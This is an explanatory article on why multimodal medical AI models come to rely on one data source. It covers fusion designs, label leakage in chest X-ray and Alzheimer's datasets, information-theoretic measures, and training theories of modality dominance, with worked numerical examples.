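# Reliance on a single data source in multimodal medical AI models

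## How medical models combine several kinds of patient data

Multimodal medical models are machine-learning systems that take in more than one kind of data about a patient, such as a scan, the notes in the record and a table of laboratory values, and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or an answer to a question. Each kind of data is called a modality. Clinicians routinely combine modalities. For example, a hazy patch on a chest X-ray suggests pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a raised white cell count. Huang, Pareek and colleagues explain in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (2020) that a similar patch in a patient with neither sign may mean fluid, a partly collapsed lung or cancer.

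A model can receive both an image and text and still base its answer on only one of them. For example, it might correctly call a case abnormal when given a chest X-ray and text from the patient's record, then give the same answer when the X-ray is replaced with a normal one from another patient. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-ray cases, replacing each X-ray with one that had the opposite diagnosis and leaving the text unchanged. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15.5% of the previously correct answers changed. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, matched the original patient's diagnosis in 83% of cases with the right X-ray and 82% with the wrong one.

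In that experiment, the text was the dominant modality, meaning the input that the output mostly depends on, and the X-ray was secondary. In the extreme case, called modality collapse, changing or removing a secondary input leaves the output almost unchanged. This can happen in both main families of multimodal system, although they process their inputs quite differently.

### Fusion models

A fusion model has one fixed prediction task, such as estimating the risk of death in hospital. It usually starts with encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, a list of numbers summarizing its content. Fusion models differ in where they combine the vectors or predictions from different modalities.

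In early fusion, the different kinds of data are combined before they reach the model that makes the prediction. Shahid and Iqbal (2026) give an example in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*. Their image encoder, which had been trained on everyday photographs, turned each chest X-ray into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A language encoder turned the clinical indication, a short note on why the examination was ordered, into a vector of 768. They joined the vectors for two X-rays and one indication end to end, added a flag for each input to mark whether it was present, and fed the result to a small classifier. The classifier produced a probability for each of five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They trained the classifier and kept the encoders fixed.

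For a single X-ray and a single note, the simplest classifier of this kind computes

score = (w₁ · image vector) + (w₂ · text vector) + b

and squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from training. If training leaves w₁ close to zero, the X-ray drops out of the prediction, and nothing in the design prevents that.

Joint fusion, also known as intermediate fusion, combines vectors in a similar way but also uses the training error to update the encoders, so the image encoder learns to extract whatever helps the combined prediction. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 breast cancer model of this type, which Yala and colleagues trained on mammograms together with age, family history and other risk factors. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, uses the term more broadly, for any design in which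 the modalities interact inside the network. Many such designs rely on attention, which computes how heavily to weight every other element of the input when processing each element. With attention across modalities, a mention of fever in the notes can raise the weight on one region of the X-ray.

Late fusion uses a separate model for each modality, then combines their predictions in a final step by averaging them, taking a vote, or passing them to another classifier. In another study reviewed by Huang and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues predicted which patients would develop multiple sclerosis within two years by averaging the probabilities from a brain-scan model and a model of clinical features. Alfattni considers late fusion easier to audit and sometimes better at handling missing inputs. However, the fever cannot change how the hazy patch counts toward the prediction. Equal averaging also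 doesn't guarantee equal influence, because a model whose probabilities barely vary between patients has little effect on their ranking.

Terms for the fusion strategies vary. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* notes that many taxonomies exist, and lists "data-level" and "feature-level" fusion as other names for early fusion. Of the 17 studies Huang and colleagues reviewed, 11 used early fusion, four used joint fusion and three used late fusion (one study tried two). No strategy was consistently best.

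### Vision-language models

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It outputs text, so one system can answer many questions about an image. MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google, is a typical example. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues built it on Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 and trained the image encoder further on medical images paired with text (*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, 2026).

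The model first resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder then divides it into 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, in a 64-by-64 grid. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which examines a small version of Gemma 3, the model pools these patches into 256 tokens, one for every sixteen patches. A token is the unit a language model processes, normally a word or part of one. The model then projects the image tokens into the same numerical space as the word tokens, so that the language model can process both in one sequence.

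In *ModaLens* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues gave MedGemma a single sequence containing an X-ray, then the radiologist's written report, then a question about one finding. From that sequence, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including "Yes" and "No", and generates its answer one token at a time.

Gu, Sie and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) that image tokens in Gemma 3 can exchange information with one another but cannot draw on a question that comes after them. The model therefore summarizes the X-ray the same way whether the question concerns a fracture or an enlarged heart. It picks out the relevant part only when it processes the tokens that follow. Gemma 4 12B, one of the models compared in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), differs in structure because it has no separate image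 encoder.

A fusion model takes a vector of fixed length, so the designer must replace a missing scan with zeros or some other stand-in. A vision-language model needs no stand-in, because it still receives a grammatical question, and often a report, and can produce a fluent answer from that text alone.

### Shortcuts within one input

Shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sign of the disease, predates multimodal medical models. Some of the best-known cases are chest X-ray classifiers that used only images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) cite earlier medical classifiers that picked up scanner artifacts, features correlated with race, and traces of a hospital's imaging process that correlated with disease prevalence.

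If 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia but only 2% of those from another do, and the two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different marks on the images, a classifier trained on the pooled images can perform fairly well by detecting which scanner was used. At a third hospital, the marks don't help predict pneumonia, so the classifier no longer performs well. The cue a model relied on is often hard to identify afterwards. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports a robust statistical relationship between how well chest X-ray models perform and how likely the diagnosis already looked from the patient's discharge summary, but does not trace it to particular features of the image.

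The scanner-detecting classifier's score collapses without the image, so an audit that measured only dependence on the image would pass it. Its fault is that it relies on the wrong part of the image. In the swap experiment, by contrast, the models used almost nothing from the X-ray, though what they took from the text may have been medically sound. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) likewise treats modality collapse and shortcut learning as distinct but related failures.

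A model takes a single-modality shortcut when it scores well on the test data by relying on one modality, but either ignores useful evidence in another or depends on a cue that will not be reliable in practice. Both problems can occur together, for instance when a model ignores the scan and bases its answer on a phrase from one hospital's note template. Relying on one modality is not always an error, and a separate test is needed to tell when it is.

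### What the scores measure

Three measures recur in this literature, and an invented example shows how they differ. In it, a model predicts whether a finding is present in each of 200 patients, 40 of whom have it.

| | Model answers Yes | Model answers No |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present (40) | 32 | 8 |
| Finding absent (160) | 48 | 112 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which here is (32 + 112) / 200, or 72%. A model that output No for everyone would score 160 / 200, or 80%, but detect no cases.

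Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity (the share of patients with the finding whom the model identifies, here 32 / 40 = 80%) and specificity (the share of patients without the finding whom the model correctly identifies as not having it, here 112 / 160 = 70%). The model in the table gets 75%. The model that always answers No gets 50%, the mean of 0% and 100%, as does a model that always answers Yes. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, answered Yes to every question. On the questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was 59.7%, because the finding usually was present, but its balanced accuracy was 50%.

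AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that return a graded score, and it does not depend on the cut-off between Yes and No. Pairing each of the 40 patients who have the finding with each of the 160 who do not gives 6,400 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the finding has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the model in the table answered only Yes or No, it would order 32 × 112 = 3,584 pairs correctly, tie on 2,432 and order 384 incorrectly. Its AUROC would be (3,584 + 1,216) / 6,400 = 0.75, which equals its balanced accuracy, as it always does for yes-or-no output. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

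All three compare outputs with labels, so a model that used only the notes could score the same on each as a model that weighed the notes against the scan.

### The datasets and their labels

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets. MIMIC-IV holds the records of adults admitted to intensive care or the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication and diagnoses. *MMTA* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV with a companion release that adds discharge summaries and other free text. Labels depend on the task. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) took patients' conditions from diagnosis codes and deaths from discharge status.

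MIMIC-CXR comes from the same hospital and contains about 377,000 chest X-rays and 227,000 radiology reports, according to *From large language models to multimodal AI* (Buess, Keicher and colleagues, 2025). Some patients appear in both collections, so researchers can link scans to records, as *MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) does for its five prediction tasks. Software extracts MIMIC-CXR's labels from the report text. CheXpert is a separate collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays with reports, also labelled largely by software. Both datasets use the same 14 label categories, which are named after CheXpert.

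Labels derived from radiology reports cause label leakage when the model also receives the report. Label leakage means that an input contains the answer or was used to decide it. In Shahid and Iqbal's tests, a classifier given only the report reached an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.780 for X-rays plus the clinical indication. The swap experiment, which used MIMIC-CXR, may have the same problem, because Restrepo and colleagues describe their text in some places as the radiology report and in others as the clinical history. If it was the report, the models were using the source of the labels, and it is less surprising that the X-ray had little effect on their output.

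The INSPECT dataset pairs chest CT scans with radiology reports and health records to study pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Its diagnosis labels come from the reports, and its labels for later outcomes come from the health records. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) combines microscope images of tumours with gene expression, other molecular data and clinical details. Its survival labels come from patient follow-up. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) collects brain scans, genetic data, laboratory markers and cognitive tests, and its clinicians base their diagnoses partly on the cognitive tests.

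The remaining datasets consist of questions. VQA-RAD has 315 radiology images and about 3,500 question-and-answer pairs written by clinicians. ReXVQA contains multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with answers derived from radiology reports. Each question in the NEJM Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, includes a clinical image, a choice of diagnoses and usually a short description of the patient. The journal supplies the answer.

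## When relying on one source is a mistake

Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of patients correctly from a laboratory test and a scan, and still gets 90% right after an auditor removes the scan. Four situations could produce those scores.

A model that relies on a laboratory test and ignores a scan is making a mistake if the scan holds further evidence about the diagnosis, or if the laboratory test is an unreliable cue that predicts the diagnosis in the test data but will not do so in use. Ignoring the scan is correct if it is uninformative, with no bearing on the diagnosis. If the scan is redundant, carrying only evidence that the laboratory test already supplies, ignoring it does no harm as long as the laboratory test is available.

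A quantity called conditional mutual information helps to separate these situations. Write Y for the diagnosis, X₁ for the dominant input and X₂ for the secondary one. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: a diagnosis with a 50% chance of being present has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has 0. Then

I(Y;X₂|X₁) = H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂)

The first term is the average uncertainty about Y after seeing X₁, and the second is the average uncertainty after seeing both inputs. The difference is the information X₂ adds to X₁. The simpler quantity I(Y;X₂) measures the information X₂ provides about Y on its own.

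| Situation | Information in X₂ alone | Information X₂ adds to X₁ | Effect of ignoring X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative input | None | None | None |
| Redundant input | Some | None | None until X₁ is missing or wrong |
| Neglected evidence | Usually some | Some | Worse probabilities, sometimes worse decisions |
| Unreliable cue in X₁ | Varies | Often little in the test data, more in use | Errors once the cue fails |

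These quantities describe the data, and experiments on a particular model are needed to determine whether it uses what X₂ adds. The values also apply only to the population in which they were measured. If X₁ predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly in the test data, X₂ can add almost nothing there, even if it would be very useful at a hospital where X₁ predicts poorly. Calculations on the test data alone therefore cannot rule out that X₁'s predictions depend on an unreliable cue.

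### A laboratory test and a scan

An input can add information without changing accuracy. In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients have a disease. The laboratory test is right 90% of the time and the scan 80%, for patients with the disease and for those without it. Within each group, the tests' errors are independent.

| Results | With the disease | Without the disease | Chance of disease |
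|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 360 | 10 | 97.3% |
| Laboratory positive, scan negative | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| Laboratory negative, scan positive | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| Both negative | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

In every row, the laboratory test gives the more likely answer. The best combined decision therefore always follows the test, whatever the scan shows, and is right for 900 patients, the same number as the test alone.

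The second test changes how sure the model should be. With the laboratory test alone, confidence is 90% for everyone. With both tests, it should be 97.3% for the 74% of patients whose results agree and 69.2% for the 26% whose results conflict. AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.954. If a clinic sends patients home only when their chance of disease is below 5%, it could send nobody home using the laboratory test alone, because a negative result still leaves a 10% chance. With both tests, it could send home 370 patients, of whom 10 would have the disease.

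The difference is larger when the laboratory test is missing. A model that learned to read the scan still reaches 80% accuracy, while one that ignored the scan can only guess and is right 50% of the time. So unchanged accuracy does not show that an input is worthless.

The laboratory test removes 0.531 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, and the scan removes another 0.105 if the two tests' errors are independent. A scan that simply copied the laboratory result and flipped one copy in eight at random would also be right 80% of the time (0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8). But it would add 0 bits, because the laboratory result would have a 90% chance of being right whether or not the scan matched it. Both scans have the same accuracy on their own, so an auditor needs data from patients who had both tests to tell the scans apart.

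### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition splits the information further. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out the usual four parts. Redundancy, R, is information about Y that both inputs carry. Uniqueness, U₁ or U₂, is information that only one of them carries. Synergy, S, emerges only from considering the two together. The parts satisfy

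I(Y;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y;X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y;X₂) = R + U₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives I(Y;X₂|X₁) = U₂ + S, so a secondary input adds its unique information plus the synergy. Pure synergy occurs if, for example, two independent markers are each positive in half of all patients and a disease is present exactly when they differ. The two markers together then determine the diagnosis, although either one alone gives no information about it.

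*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that the decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so it needs one more definition. In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues based theirs on decisions. X₂ has unique information if, for some choice with some set of rewards, a person who sees only X₂ would choose better than a person who sees only X₁. They measure this information, U₂, as the lowest value of I(Y;X₂|X₁) across all the ways the two inputs could relate to each other while each keeps its own relationship to Y.

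In the example, the permitted arrangements include the scan that copies the laboratory test, and that scan adds nothing. The independent scan therefore has no unique information either. Its redundancy with the laboratory test is 0.278 bits, and all 0.105 bits that it adds count as synergy. *On extractable shared information* (2017) gives the general rule that an input has zero unique information exactly when it is statistically equivalent to a degraded version of the other input. An auditor who dropped every input with zero unique information would discard the independent scan, even though it adds useful information.

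In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated the unique information in each input, the redundancy between inputs and their synergy for real datasets. On a task from the MIMIC hospital records, one input had 0.17 bits of unique information and the other had none, with 0.05 bits of redundancy and 0.01 bits of synergy. For survival in lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer in the TCGA collection, only the genomic data had a value clearly above zero. For pancreatic cancer, also in TCGA, the synergy between tissue images and genomic data was 0.15 bits, more than the unique information in either. A model that ignored the images would lose little on the glioma task but a good deal on the pancreatic one.

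Those estimates are rough. When Liang and colleagues tested the estimator they used for MIMIC on artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, it gave only 0.15 bits of synergy and wrongly assigned 0.11 bits to redundancy. It correctly identified the largest component, but an estimate near zero is weak grounds for discarding an input.

### A report beside the X-ray it describes

A radiology report is a person's written interpretation of the X-ray. In *CheXFuse*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) trained models to label cases from an Indiana University collection as normal or abnormal, using the X-ray and the findings section of its report. The models reached 70.5% accuracy with the X-ray alone, 95.3% with the report alone and 95.7% with both. The gain over the report alone was not statistically significant on the 211 test cases.

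They also hid many of the diagnostic words and stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and the report alone still gave 94.9%. The blanks may have helped, since the procedure always hid the phrases typical of a normal report. In 38 test cases, the image-only model and the masked-text model gave different answers in all three training runs. The fusion model gave the same answer as the masked-text model every time and was right in 37 cases.

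Whether relying on the report alone is a mistake depends on what Y means. If Y is a label taken from the report, the X-ray provides no further information about it, so the model is right to follow the text. Such a model has little clinical use, however, because a radiologist has already read the image. If Y is the patient's actual condition, the X-ray may show something the radiologist missed. Catching such findings is the main reason to run a model after the report is written, and a model that repeats the report cannot do so. Raju and colleagues therefore present their experiment as a test of fusion methods, not as a simulation of screening before a radiologist has read the image.

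### A cognitive test that helped define the diagnosis

ADNI's physicians base their diagnoses partly on cognitive tests, including the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory, orientation and other mental abilities. *Functional and Clinical* (Warren and Moustafa, 2026) also lists an interview, a memory test and the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale of dementia severity. A model that predicts ADNI's diagnosis from these scores is partly reconstructing the physicians' rule.

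In *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Nicolae and Mocanu (2026) measured how much a second data source improved on brain scans alone. Their models sorted 63 scans into normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy was 58.7% with the scan alone, 73.0% with the volumes of four brain regions added, and 87.3% with cognitive scores added instead. They attribute the highest figure to leakage and treat it as an upper bound, not as a result about imaging.

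The cognitive scores may also have weakened what the model learned from the scans. During training, Nicolae and Mocanu pushed the encoder's summary of each scan to match either the patient's cognitive scores or the brain volumes. They then tested how well the image branch could separate mild impairment from normal cognition without the clinical data table. It got 52.4% after training with cognitive scores, which is close to chance, and 73.8% after training with volumes. They call the gap suggestive because it amounts to nine scans and each result comes from a single training run.

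Conditional mutual information cannot detect this problem because it takes the label as given. Once the model has the scores that defined Y, the scan can add very little information about Y, even if it shows a lot about the disease. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which models that receive the defining measurements predict almost perfectly but do not transfer to data without those measurements.

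Researchers disagree about how many tests to exclude. Warren and Moustafa removed only the ones that ADNI's physicians used and kept five others, including the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and a word-learning test. With those, their model reached 90% accuracy on 52 people, compared with 58% from functional brain scans alone. Nicolae and Mocanu put the same word-learning test in their high-leakage group. Excluding more tests is safer when judging what a scan contributes, because a second memory test partly stands in for the one that set the label. This doesn't mean a clinic should withhold the scores, which Nicolae and Mocanu themselves call legitimate clinical inputs.

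Whether relying on one source is a mistake also depends on the prediction task. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) built one system for several tasks and gave each task its own list of forbidden inputs. For the current diagnosis, they barred the MMSE and all other cognitive and functional tests. For predicting whether a patient would get worse within three years, they allowed most of those tests, because a clinician would have the results when making the forecast and the results are not the future outcome. Some overlap remains, since the later diagnosis will partly depend on repeating the same tests. But a patient's current score is evidence about their future condition, so a model that relies heavily on it may be using the record well.

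### A history that changes how a radiologist reads an image

Radiologists also use text when they read images, and they are usually right to. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, most of which had the same readers interpret the same images with different amounts of clinical information. In a 1992 study by Song and colleagues, eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays, with a mean AUROC of 0.75 without the patient's history and 0.84 with it. But two studies found no change in accuracy, and the studies' median quality score was only 4 out of 9.

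The timing of the history seems to matter. In another study in the review, Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers interpret 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they got the history before viewing the image, 0.693 when they got it afterwards and 0.675 without it. This suggests that the history helped mainly by guiding what readers looked for. Experience may matter as well. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that a resident benefited more than two experienced radiologists did, though the study included few patients.

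A patient's history can also mislead people. In a 1981 experiment with seven chest X-rays, Doubilet and Herman found that a suggestive history raised detection of abnormalities from 38% to 84%. All nine false positives were findings the history had suggested. Leslie and colleagues found five cases in which the request for a CT scan contained wrong information, and in three of them the report became less accurate after the radiologist read the request.

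Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, report that on 945 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge, the models did better when the accompanying text was longer, but people did not. This seems to conflict with the evidence that a history helps readers. However, the longer texts came with different images, which may have been harder. The studies that kept the images fixed are better evidence of a history's effect on readers, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists and pathologists use text to improve their diagnoses.

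The same scan result can justify different conclusions in patients with different histories. Suppose a scan is right 80% of the time, both in patients who have the disease and in those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by four, and a negative result divides them by four. If the chance of disease based on the history is 50%, a positive scan raises it to 80%. If the chance is 10%, a positive scan raises it only to 31%, so the patient is still probably healthy, while a negative scan lowers it to under 3%. A radiologist who uses the history properly therefore still adjusts the probability in response to the image, even when the most likely diagnosis stays the same. A model whose probability barely changes when someone replaces an informative image is not reasoning this way.

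### When dominance is rational

Much single-source reliance is probably sensible, because some inputs are better than others. In the invented example, a doctor who had to give a yes-or-no answer should follow the laboratory test every time. Scans cost money and some expose patients to radiation, so a model that performs equally well without them has an advantage.

Adding a weak input can also hurt performance, because a model trained on limited data may learn noise from it. With the masked reports, one of Raju and colleagues' simpler fusion designs detected 83.3% of abnormal cases at a threshold chosen for about 95% specificity, compared with 93.0% for the text-only model. The fusion design's results also varied widely between training runs. Given that result, a developer could reasonably leave the image out.

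Such a developer still has to show what happens when the dominant input is missing. Suppose both models are right for 90% of patients with complete records, but one patient in five has no laboratory result. The model that learned to use the scan would then be right for 88% of all patients, and the model that ignored it for 82%. The developer could close the gap with a separate scan-only model, or could show that the laboratory result is almost never absent. A low estimate of an input's unique information is not enough to show that losing the input would do little harm. Across the models that Liang and colleagues tested, the loss from removing an input correlated strongly with its unique information (0.8), but among inputs with almost no unique information, the loss still correlated with synergy (0.73).

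The developer also has to examine the cases in which the inputs conflict, even if the dominant input is right in most of them. In the example, the laboratory test is right in 180 of the 260 conflicts, so following it is the best choice, but a model that does not use the scan reports 90% confidence when 69% is warranted. The difference matters if a doctor uses the confidence to decide whether to repeat the test.

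A rise in conflicts can also be a sign that the dominant input has become less reliable. If the laboratory test were right only 70% of the time at a new hospital, the share of patients with conflicting results would rise from 26% to 38%. The scan would be right in 63% of those conflicts, but a model that had never learned to read it would always follow the laboratory test.

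## Why training settles on one source

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. The loss doesn't depend on which inputs the model used. If one input is enough to predict most of the training labels, the model can reach a low loss before it has learned much from the others.

Several theories describe in detail how training settles on one source. Most of the experiments behind them used hand gestures, everyday objects or video clips, and the proofs concern networks much simpler than the ones developers build for hospitals.

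### The greedy learner hypothesis

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that a multimodal network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and does not learn to use the others.

When a model's text and image branches share one loss, both receive large updates at first because the model's predictions are guesses and the error is large. If the words in the notes are easier to connect to the diagnosis than the patterns in the scan, the text branch improves first, and soon the combined prediction is right for most patients. The size of each update depends on the remaining error, so the image branch now receives only small updates, although it has learned little. Training often stops around this point because the loss has almost stopped falling.

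Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, write the gradient for a branch, which sets the direction and size of its update, as a product of three factors:

gradient = (effect of the combined vector on the loss) × (effect of the branch's vector on the combined vector) × (effect of the branch's weights on its vector)

The first factor comes from the shared loss, and it shrinks for every branch once any one branch has removed most of the error. In one model that judged a speaker's sentiment from text, audio and video, the loss for text fell quickly while the losses for audio and video stayed almost flat.

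The network that Wu and colleagues studied differs slightly from this description. Each branch makes its own prediction and has its own loss. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the final output averages the two predictions. Layers between the branches pass information in both directions, so a branch with a difficult input can reduce its loss by using information from the other branch, without learning much from its own input.

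They tested the idea on 1,532 short videos of 25 hand gestures, recorded simultaneously by a colour camera and a depth camera. Their measure of reliance, conditional utilization, is the share of a branch's accuracy that disappears when it loses information from the other input. In one model, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour. This was an early, non-medical result. The second camera still helped despite the imbalance, since networks with both inputs averaged 79.8% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the best single-input network.

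To measure how fast a network learns from each input, Wu and colleagues first defined the relative size of an update to a group of weights θ at step i:

μ(θ; i) = ‖gradient‖² / ‖θ‖²

They then compared the weights that bring depth information into the colour branch with that branch's own weights, adding up the updates over all the steps so far:

speed(depth | colour) = log [ Σ μ(weights bringing in depth) / Σ μ(colour branch's own weights) ]

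A high value means the colour branch is learning mostly from depth. Across 60 training runs on the gesture data, the imbalance in learning speed and the imbalance in utilization had similar distributions. This correlation could have another cause, but adjusting the speeds during training also reduced the imbalance in utilization, which is better evidence that speed matters.

In a control experiment, both branches received copies of the same input. Either copy could dominate, and the average imbalance was about zero. With two different inputs, the average imbalance was about 0.4 on the gesture task and 0.1 on a task that used front and rear views of objects. Which input dominates therefore depends partly on the inputs and partly on chance.

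The input a model learns from fastest may be unreliable. In another of their experiments, each example paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour was almost enough to identify the digit in the training data but was a poor guide in the evaluation data. A network given only the grey images reached 99% accuracy, while one given both reached 45%. Kaffeza and colleagues produced the same failure with artificial data. Their model got 99.2% of test cases right when the faster-to-learn input remained informative at test time, but 10.1% when that input's link to the label held only in the training data. In both cases, training accuracy was 100% and a standard measure of dominance during training flagged the faster input. From such training results alone, a developer could not tell whether a model relied on a good clinical signal or on one hospital's note template.

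### A two-input example

A very small model is enough to produce this kind of dominance. Let the label y be +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it. The text input is 3y and the image input is y, so either one identifies the disease perfectly and they differ only in scale. The model has a weight u for text and a weight v for the image, both starting at zero, and computes

score = u · 3y + v · y

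The sigmoid function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the margin, m = 3u + v, which is large when the model is confidently right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Let r be the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer, which is 1 / (1 + eᵐ). Each training step with step size η adds 3ηr to u and ηr to v. The text weight is therefore always three times the image weight. Since the text value is also three times as large, text contributes nine times as much to the margin as the image does, or 90% of it.

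When the margin reaches 5, u is 1.5 and v is 0.5:

| Inputs the model receives | Margin | Confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Text only | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Image only | 0.5 | 62.2% |

By then r has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so the image weight is growing about 75 times more slowly than at the start. A separate model trained only on the image would be 93% confident after the same amount of training with very small steps. The image is equally easy to learn from in both models, but in the joint model the text has already removed most of the error that the image weight would learn from.

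More training would not help much. For the joint model to be 99.3% confident from the image alone, v would have to reach 5 and the total margin 50. Updates shrink exponentially as the margin grows, so reaching those values would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much training.

With the image alone, the model still gives the more likely answer for every patient, since 62% is above 50%. But a small error in the text value can change that answer. If the software fills in a missing text value with −0.4 instead of 0, a patient with the disease gets a score of −0.6 from the text and +0.5 from the image, and the model classifies that patient as healthy.

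The two inputs are equally informative here. Tripling the image values before training would give them equal influence, which is one reason developers usually put inputs on a common scale. Rescaling helps less with real scans, because the model also needs time to learn which patterns matter.

### The unimodal phase in deeper networks

The imbalance gets much larger if each branch has two layers of weights. Suppose the text passes through weights u₁ and u₂ and the image through v₁ and v₂, so that the margin is

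m = 3u₁u₂ + v₁v₂

and all four weights start at 0.01. The update to u₁ is now 3ηr · u₂, and the update to v₁ is ηr · v₂. Each weight's growth depends on the size of its partner, so small weights grow slowly and an early lead compounds. With very small steps, the factor by which the text weights have grown is always the cube of the factor for the image weights.

When the margin reaches 5, the text weights have grown 129-fold, to about 1.29, and the image weights only fivefold, to about 0.05. Text supplies more than 99.9% of the margin, so the extra layer has reduced the model's dependence on the image from weak to almost none. The model's confidence is again 99.3% with both inputs, but with the image alone it is 50.1%, close to chance.

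Theorists call the period in which a network has learned from one input and barely started on the other a unimodal phase. They have analysed it in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. The phase lasts longer when the branches for the two inputs join at a deeper layer. If the network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data, its bias toward the first input can become permanent, because it may fit every training example from that input and leave no error to drive learning from the second. These results are proved for linear networks and extend to nonlinear networks only in certain settings.

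Early fusion should shorten the phase, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will use both inputs. *MiMIC* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that search a collection of images in response to a written query. Marvel fuses early, by feeding image features into a language model together with each image's caption. UniVL-DR encodes images and captions separately and adds the results. Without the captions, Marvel placed 9.5% of the relevant images among its top 100 results, compared with 34.8% for UniVL-DR.

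Marvel's language model had learned from text before it received any image features, whereas both branches in the linear example start from equally small weights. This head start may explain the difference, although the two systems also differ in other ways. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the starting point matters. Its experiments trained an audio network and a video network separately for different lengths of time, then began joint training from 25 combinations of the two. The combinations differed greatly in how much each input could contribute when joint training began, and some favoured audio from the first step.

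### Modality competition

In the two-layer example, the network came to rely on text because the text signal was stronger. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that, under certain assumptions, random starting weights can also determine which input a network learns from.

Their theorem concerns a task with two modalities and a large number K of classes. Every class has its own pattern in each modality. In most examples, both patterns are strong enough to identify the class. The pattern is too weak in a small share of examples, μ₁ for the first modality and μ₂ for the second, and they call the data from that modality insufficient. Each modality has a single-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs to score each class. All trainable weights start as small random numbers, and gradient descent trains both encoders on one shared loss.

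Training then has two phases. At the start, some neurons happen to match the pattern for a class slightly better in one modality than in the other. The match grows at each step approximately as

new match = old match + η · A · (old match)^(q−1)

where A is a factor of roughly constant size and q is a whole number, at least 3, that comes from the shape of the neurons' response. Because growth depends on a power of the current match, a small lead becomes a large one. With q = 3 and the same A for both modalities, suppose the two matches start at 0.010 and 0.009. By the time the first has reached 1, the second is only about 0.08, so a lead of 11% has become a twelvefold difference.

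The second phase begins once the leading modality's neurons respond strongly. The loss falls quickly, while the other modality's neurons stay near their starting level until training has almost converged. The network ends with no errors on the training data, so the training score can't be used to detect that one encoder has failed to learn some of its patterns.

The modality a network learns from can differ from class to class. If the theorem holds for X-rays and notes, a network could learn one diagnosis from the image and another from the text. It is more likely to learn from the modality with the stronger signal, but there is always some chance that it learns from the weaker one.

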